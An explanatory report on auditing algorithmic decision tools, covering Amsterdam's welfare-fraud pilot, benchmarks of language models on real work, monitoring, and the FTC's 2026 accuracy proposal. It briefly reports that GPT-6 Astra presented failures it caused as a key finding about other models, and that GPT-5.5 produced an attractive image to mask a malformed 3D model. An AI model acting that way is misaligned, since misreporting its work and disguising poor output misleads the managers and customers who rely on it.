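The city flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. (The 7% is what caseworkers flagged, so the true share may differ.)

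Raising the cut-off could have fixed this but wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may be chance, given the size of the pilot, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, decided he could not justify continuing with a model that had shown such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

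Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city was still choosing a biased process. He has a point, but the city had little reason to switch, since the model wasn't clearly better at the job in the pilot either.

The city's public claims about how well the model works still rest on tests from before the pilot. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch government list of algorithms, now marks the model as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff.

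### Language models at work

A model's rank on benchmarks doesn't reliably show how good its work will be. Two recent tests measure that work more directly.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans, animations and data analyses. People compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

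Part of that rise may come from better tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the earlier Fable 5 and describes a setup with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises the work. A company that types the same request into a chat window shouldn't expect the same result.

The Center also tried to replace the human judges with a model. It set the automated judge's threshold using older models, then applied it to newer ones:

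| | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge was scoring a different population and overrated that population by a factor of two to three. This can happen when the output looks better than it is. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed. A judge or customer who looked only at the picture would accept the work.

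Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that a model can do a whole job.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the six recent models covered in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

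A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements, not that a company can hand over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised all of the output if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

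Models sometimes reach the standard. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Monitoring after launch

A deployer can catch many of these problems by logging, for each case, the system's version and settings, its output, the staff's decision and the eventual outcome. It also helps to track how often staff overrule the system. Staff who never overrule it may have stopped checking its output, and a system that they nearly always overrule wastes their time.

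The deployer should rerun the reference set after every change to the model, instructions or settings. Suppose the old version of a document reader got 380 of 400 cases right and the new one got 372, with 16 new errors and 8 old ones corrected. Accuracy fell by 8 / 400, or 2 points, and the formula for paired tests given earlier gives a standard error of √24 / 400, or 1.2 points. The drop could still be chance, but staff can read the 16 new errors in an hour and see whether they have something in common. If the provider doesn't announce its updates, the deployer can rerun part of the set every week.

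Selection rates by group need no correct answers, so they give the earliest warning. They also vary by chance, and the company has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. Suppose the invented résumé screener passed 50% of men in testing, and 200 men apply each month:

| Alarm if the monthly rate is outside | False alarms | Chance of noticing a real fall to 42% in any one month |
|---|---|---|
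| 43% to 57% | About 1 month in 25 | About 60% |
| 39% to 61% | Fewer than 1 month in 500 | About 20% |

With the wider range, the company would take about five months on average to notice the fall. The narrower range would give a company tracking seven groups of this size three or four false alarms a year. A sensible compromise is to use the narrower range, investigate the first alarm, and treat a second in a row as a real fall.

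The alarm doesn't show what went wrong, but comparing it with the reference set helps:

| Selection rates | Results on the reference set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Different applicants, perhaps because of a new advertising campaign |
| Changed | Changed | A different model, setting or instruction |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but staff overrule the tool more often | Changes in the job, or in how staff use the tool |

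Some changes justify a new audit and not just another look at the figures:

- a new underlying model or a new cut-off;
- a new kind of job, country, language or customer;
- an alarm that lasts for two periods and that nobody can explain;
- a reference set whose cases no longer resemble current ones.

Monitoring gets harder when the tool affects the outcomes it predicts. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders count towards a confirmed case under the criteria Wong and colleagues used, so the alert looks right partly because the doctor followed it. If early treatment prevents the sepsis, a correct alert can look like a false alarm. The researchers call this a recognised problem with no standard solution. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small in their study.

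One partial remedy is to run a model silently, so that it scores cases but nobody sees the scores. The four health systems did this with the old version of Epic's model after switching to the new one. They could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts.

### People whom the tool rejected

Employers and lenders don't learn how the people they rejected would have done, so even perfect records lack those outcomes. A tool can therefore look excellent while wrongly rejecting many people.

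In this invented example, a lender gets 2,000 applications and approves 1,000, of which 950 repay, so its precision is 95%. Its true positive rate is 100% if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and 49% (950 / 1,950) if all of them would have. The lender can't tell from its own records where in that range the rate falls, because they show repayment only for approved applicants.

The most reliable solution is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. Suppose the lender picks 50 of the 1,000 by lot, lends to them anyway, and 30 repay. It can then estimate that 600 of the 1,000 would have repaid, which gives

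true positive rate = 950 / (950 + 600) = 61%

With only 50 loans, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 67%, which is still far narrower than 49% to 100%. The lender has also learned that it turns away about four in ten good borrowers. It can do the same for each group to check whether it turns away a larger share of good borrowers in one of them.

Learning this costs the lender the money it loses on the 20 loans that went bad. A lender can reduce that loss by offering small loans or by choosing only people just below the cut-off, though the second option teaches it nothing about those with the lowest scores. An employer can check the people its model rejects less expensively, by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from that group. A hospital can have doctors review a random sample of patients who never set off an alert.

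Other methods don't require unusual decisions but depend on stronger assumptions. A lender can look up whether the people it refused repaid loans from someone else, but not all of them will have found another lender. An employer can have recruiters read a sample of rejected résumés without seeing the scores, but this gives the recruiters' opinions rather than the applicants' job performance. Some analysts assume that rejected people would have done as well as accepted people with similar records. That assumption is risky when staff accepted people partly for reasons missing from the records, such as a good interview.

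Random selection is harder to defend when the decision burdens the people selected. To learn how many errors Smart Check missed, Amsterdam would have had to investigate people it had no reason to suspect. Before the pilot, the city had investigators re-examine past applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It could have added a random sample of unflagged applications, again with no consequences for the applicants.

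## Does reducing bias make a model less accurate?

Amsterdam's data scientists reweighted their training data to make a model less biased. Critics of such corrections often argue that they make models less accurate. The mathematical argument for this is sound if the labels are correct and the model is already the best available.

### The argument for a trade-off

Suppose a developer can choose from many possible models and picks the most accurate one. A new requirement, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, rules some of those models out, and the best of the remaining models can't beat the best of them all:

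highest accuracy with the requirement ≤ highest accuracy without it

A fairness requirement leaves the highest possible accuracy unchanged only if a model with that accuracy already meets the requirement. The same is true of any constraint, such as a rule that the model must fit on a phone. But this reasoning is about the best possible models, and a company's current model may not be one of them.

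The weaker résumé tool in the earlier worked table makes 800 correct decisions out of 1,000, and passing eight more people from group B would raise its impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.80. The effect on accuracy depends on who the eight are:

| Qualified people among the eight | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 792 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 800 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 808 | 80.8% |

The tool rejected 248 people in group B, 24 of whom were qualified. If the employer picked eight of the 248 at random, it would get about one qualified person, and accuracy would fall to about 79.4%.

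A calibrated score allows a better choice. Accuracy is highest when a tool passes everyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%, so people just below that cut-off are almost as likely to be qualified as not. If the tool also passed the next eight people, and each had a 45% chance, accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Small corrections to a well-tuned model therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but the loss per person grows further down the list.

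Different base rates limit how accurate a tool can be at a given impact ratio. Even a perfect tool has an impact ratio of only 0.60 here. To reach 0.80, it would have to pass 40 unqualified people from group B, which would reduce its accuracy to 96%. The tool with 80% accuracy is far below that limit, but the stronger screener from the first example, at 95%, is close to it. To reach 0.80, the screener would have to pass 32 more people from group B. It rejected only six qualified people there, so at least 26 of the 32 would be unqualified. If its other decisions stayed the same, its accuracy would fall to 93% at best.

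### Why an employer can't just pass eight more people

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer could lower the cut-off for everyone, but more people from group A would then pass too. If 20 more did, group B would need 19 extra passes, rather than eight, to reach 0.80.

The change therefore has to come from the model or its inputs. The employer could drop the forklift requirement described earlier, replace years of experience with a skills test, or collect more training data on group B.

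Timing also matters legally. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. An employer therefore takes less legal risk if it compares versions of a screener before using any of them on applicants.

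### When the labels are wrong

Suppose the recruiters who labelled the 1,000 résumés marked 40 qualified people in group B as unqualified. The tool, which learned from similar recruiters, rejected 32 of the 40. A corrected version passes 24 of those 32 and changes nothing else.

| | Accuracy against the recruiters' marks | Accuracy against true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80.0% | 77.6% |
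| Corrected tool | 77.6% | 80.0% |

The corrected tool is better, and its impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.88. But a company that had only the recruiters' marks would conclude that the correction had lowered the tool's accuracy by 2.4 points.

The company would see the same loss of accuracy if the recruiters had been right and the 24 people were unqualified. To find out whether the recruiters were right, it needs other evidence, such as how well similar people did once they were hired. Anyone who claims that the labels are biased or that they are sound needs such evidence.

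*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted each patient's future medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted costs accurately but was much less accurate at identifying who needed care, which was what the hospitals wanted to know.

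### Models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently

Even with correct labels, a company may be able to reduce a gap at no cost, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They may start from different random settings, use different inputs or give them different weights. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In this invented comparison, both tools treat group A as in the worked table:

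| | Original tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in group B passed | 96 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Unqualified people in group B passed | 56 of 280 | 64 of 280 |
| Accuracy for group B | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The alternative is just as accurate and meets the four-fifths rule. However, its error rates are no longer equal, because it passes 87% of qualified people in group B and only 80% in group A. Whether it is less biased again depends on the measure.

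### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A company can look for an equally effective alternative with less impact before anyone sues:

1. It decides how much accuracy the job really requires, for example at least 79%.
2. It trains many versions of the model, with different inputs, settings, labels or weights on the training cases.
3. It calculates each version's accuracy and impact ratio on applicants left out of the training data.
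4. It picks one version and tests it once more, on applicants that played no part in the choice.

With hindsight, an alternative almost always exists. Once we know who was qualified, we can see that the tool rejected 24 qualified people in group B, and that passing eight of them would have improved both accuracy and the impact ratio. Finding a rule that identifies such people in advance is hard.

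There is no reliable figure for how often companies find a less biased model that is about as accurate, because they seldom publish their searches. In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) tested the trade-off on real problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They report that they could substantially reduce the differences between groups with hardly any loss of accuracy, and that this held up over time. But they used a separate cut-off for each group, so US employers can't copy the method for race or sex.

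Upstart, an online lender, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its credit model. The firm found a version of the model that had smaller approval gaps for Black applicants but was slightly less accurate. Relman Colfax considered this version a viable alternative, but Upstart disagreed, and the review ended in 2024 without settling how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

An alternative that looks good in the search may do worse on new applicants, because its result is partly luck. Suppose a company trains 20 versions that each have a true impact ratio of 0.76, and tests each on a different batch of 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The best of the 20 measured ratios would typically be about 0.88. The effect is smaller if all the versions are tested on the same applicants, because their results tend to rise and fall together. *D-hacking* (2024), a paper named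 after the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant, warns that companies could deliberately exploit this effect. The final test in step 4 is the main protection against it.

Even that test can fail if later applicants differ from the ones in the test, as may have happened in Amsterdam's pilot.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative can work, so courts will have to judge what is reasonable. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search for alternatives, but describe these as fairly weak. The lack of data on applicants' race is probably a bigger obstacle for most companies.

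### The FTC's proposal

Whether correcting bias reduces accuracy now matters for federal policy. On 1 July, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would treat some corrections as deceiving consumers. President Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025. The commission voted 2–0 to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026).

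Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, sets out the reasoning:

- AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology allows.
- Customers trust them. According to one developer, they accept more than 90% of outputs without checking the facts.
- A company that deliberately steers outputs towards a goal customers don't expect is therefore probably deceiving them.
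- Its motive is irrelevant, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

The FTC's example of such a law is Colorado's. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects even to the narrower 2026 version because developers may be liable when their customers use a product to discriminate. The FTC seems to fear that developers will alter their models' outputs to reduce this risk. It also claims that the federal ban on deception overrides conflicting state laws.

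Under the proposal, hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception in themselves, though false claims about how often they happen may. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its model's other goals prominently and persistently. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

The public could comment until 31 July. The Federal Register lists the document only as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final policy statement would not bind courts.

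### How states and others replied

At least 20 attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, asked the FTC not to adopt the statement (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They agree that companies should answer for what they claim about their models, but reject the idea that a model is neutral until a state interferes. Developers shape outputs at every stage through their choice of data, training and later adjustments, and flaws in the data can carry over into the results. The attorneys general argue that correcting these flaws can improve a model, and that consumers probably expect products to comply with discrimination law.

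Civil-rights groups made similar points. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations noted that the FTC had not cited any case in which compliance with such a law had deceived a consumer. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* quotes the center's director of racial justice advocacy, Odette Williamson, as saying that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less".

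Several groups that share the administration's dislike of state AI laws also objected. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) agrees that a patchwork of state rules is a problem but opposes having a federal agency police models' output. In *Public Comment re*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the rules still burden innovation and expression. The Washington Legal Foundation's comment (WLF, 2026) criticises the assumption that a regulator can easily tell fact from opinion.

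The clearest support came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD calls the proposal "an important step" and asks the FTC to go further by requiring companies to disclose when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. This concern differs from bias in hiring, but both rest on the idea that customers can't judge an answer if they don't know what shaped it.

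Sayyed (2026) takes a middle position in the most detailed comment, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He agrees that AI companies have no exemption from the law on deception, that motive doesn't matter, and that fine print can't correct a misleading impression. But he argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" promise nothing specific enough to be false. He also finds the exceptions inconsistent. He argues that a model steers a user away from her goal just as much when it refuses her request on safety grounds as when its answer reflects a hidden concern for equity, yet the FTC exempts some refusals without explaining why customers would expect them.

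### Do the premises hold?

The FTC assumes that a model's output was accurate before anyone adjusted it. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, objects that accuracy is the result of adjustments, because a language model without further training only reproduces patterns in its data. It also argues that many questions have no single best answer. When the firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, all three chatbots named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but two added Henry Ford and one added Albert Einstein.

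This objection is strong for advice and opinions, but weaker for facts. The FTC gives the example of a model that changes historical facts to make up for past injustices, which would make it less accurate. However, Sayyed points out that the FTC's main evidence that companies do this is a single news story about an employee's remarks.

The FTC also assumes that avoiding a disparate impact makes outputs less accurate. In the worked table, reaching the four-fifths ratio changes accuracy by −0.8 to +0.8 points, depending on which eight people the new version passes. The assumption holds if a model is already the best available and its labels are correct. The FTC would have to show that a particular product meets both conditions, but the proposal includes no measurements of any product.

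Its opponents overstate their case too. The attorneys general write that adjustments made to comply with the law never reduce accuracy, and Williamson's statement is almost as broad. But the 95% screener would lose at least 2 points of accuracy in reaching a ratio of 0.80 if its other decisions stayed the same. Language models can also overcorrect. Claude Mythos 5.1 lost accuracy on the BBQ benchmark when it avoided correct but stereotypical answers, whatever its reason for avoiding them.

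The opponents' examples support them to different degrees:

- **Tenants.** The Lawyers' Committee describes a screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. If two applicants really are alike in everything that affects whether they will pay the rent, one of the two decisions must be wrong, so a correction can improve accuracy.
- **Job recommendations.** The ACLU (2026) cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively. Correcting this could make the algorithm better at finding qualified people but worse at predicting who will apply. Whether accuracy improves depends on which of these LinkedIn wanted to predict.
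- **Faces.** ZwillGen argues that better training data has made facial recognition work equally well for everyone. The Lawyers' Committee, citing a 2024 report by the National Academies, states that some of these systems are still less accurate for women and for Black and Asian people. More varied data can clearly improve results for groups that the old data left out, but ZwillGen gives no source for its claim that the gap has closed.

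The third premise is about what customers expect. Sayyed notes that people who accept answers without checking them may trust a model without having any view of its training goals. They may also expect it to balance accuracy against safety and the law. The FTC concedes that customers often expect a model to have several goals. An employer that buys a screener almost certainly expects it to comply with discrimination law, since the employer can be sued if it doesn't.

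The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's looks weakest. Kevin Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, points out that a company can comply with both by disclosing what it does. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), he adds that the FTC never states that any particular law conflicts with its own. Arnold & Porter suggest in reply that state laws might still obstruct the federal law's purpose by making hidden changes more likely. But Colorado's new law mainly requires disclosure and doesn't order companies to change any output.

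The strongest part of the proposal is its demand for disclosure. A provider misleads its customers if it advertises its most accurate screener but sells a version that is 0.8 points less accurate and has a better impact ratio. It could avoid this by saying, "We chose this version, which has an impact ratio of 0.80, over one that was 0.8 points more accurate in our tests but had an impact ratio of 0.76." Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear whether a general statement, such as that a model complies with anti-discrimination law, would satisfy the FTC. Customers could at least check a statement with figures.
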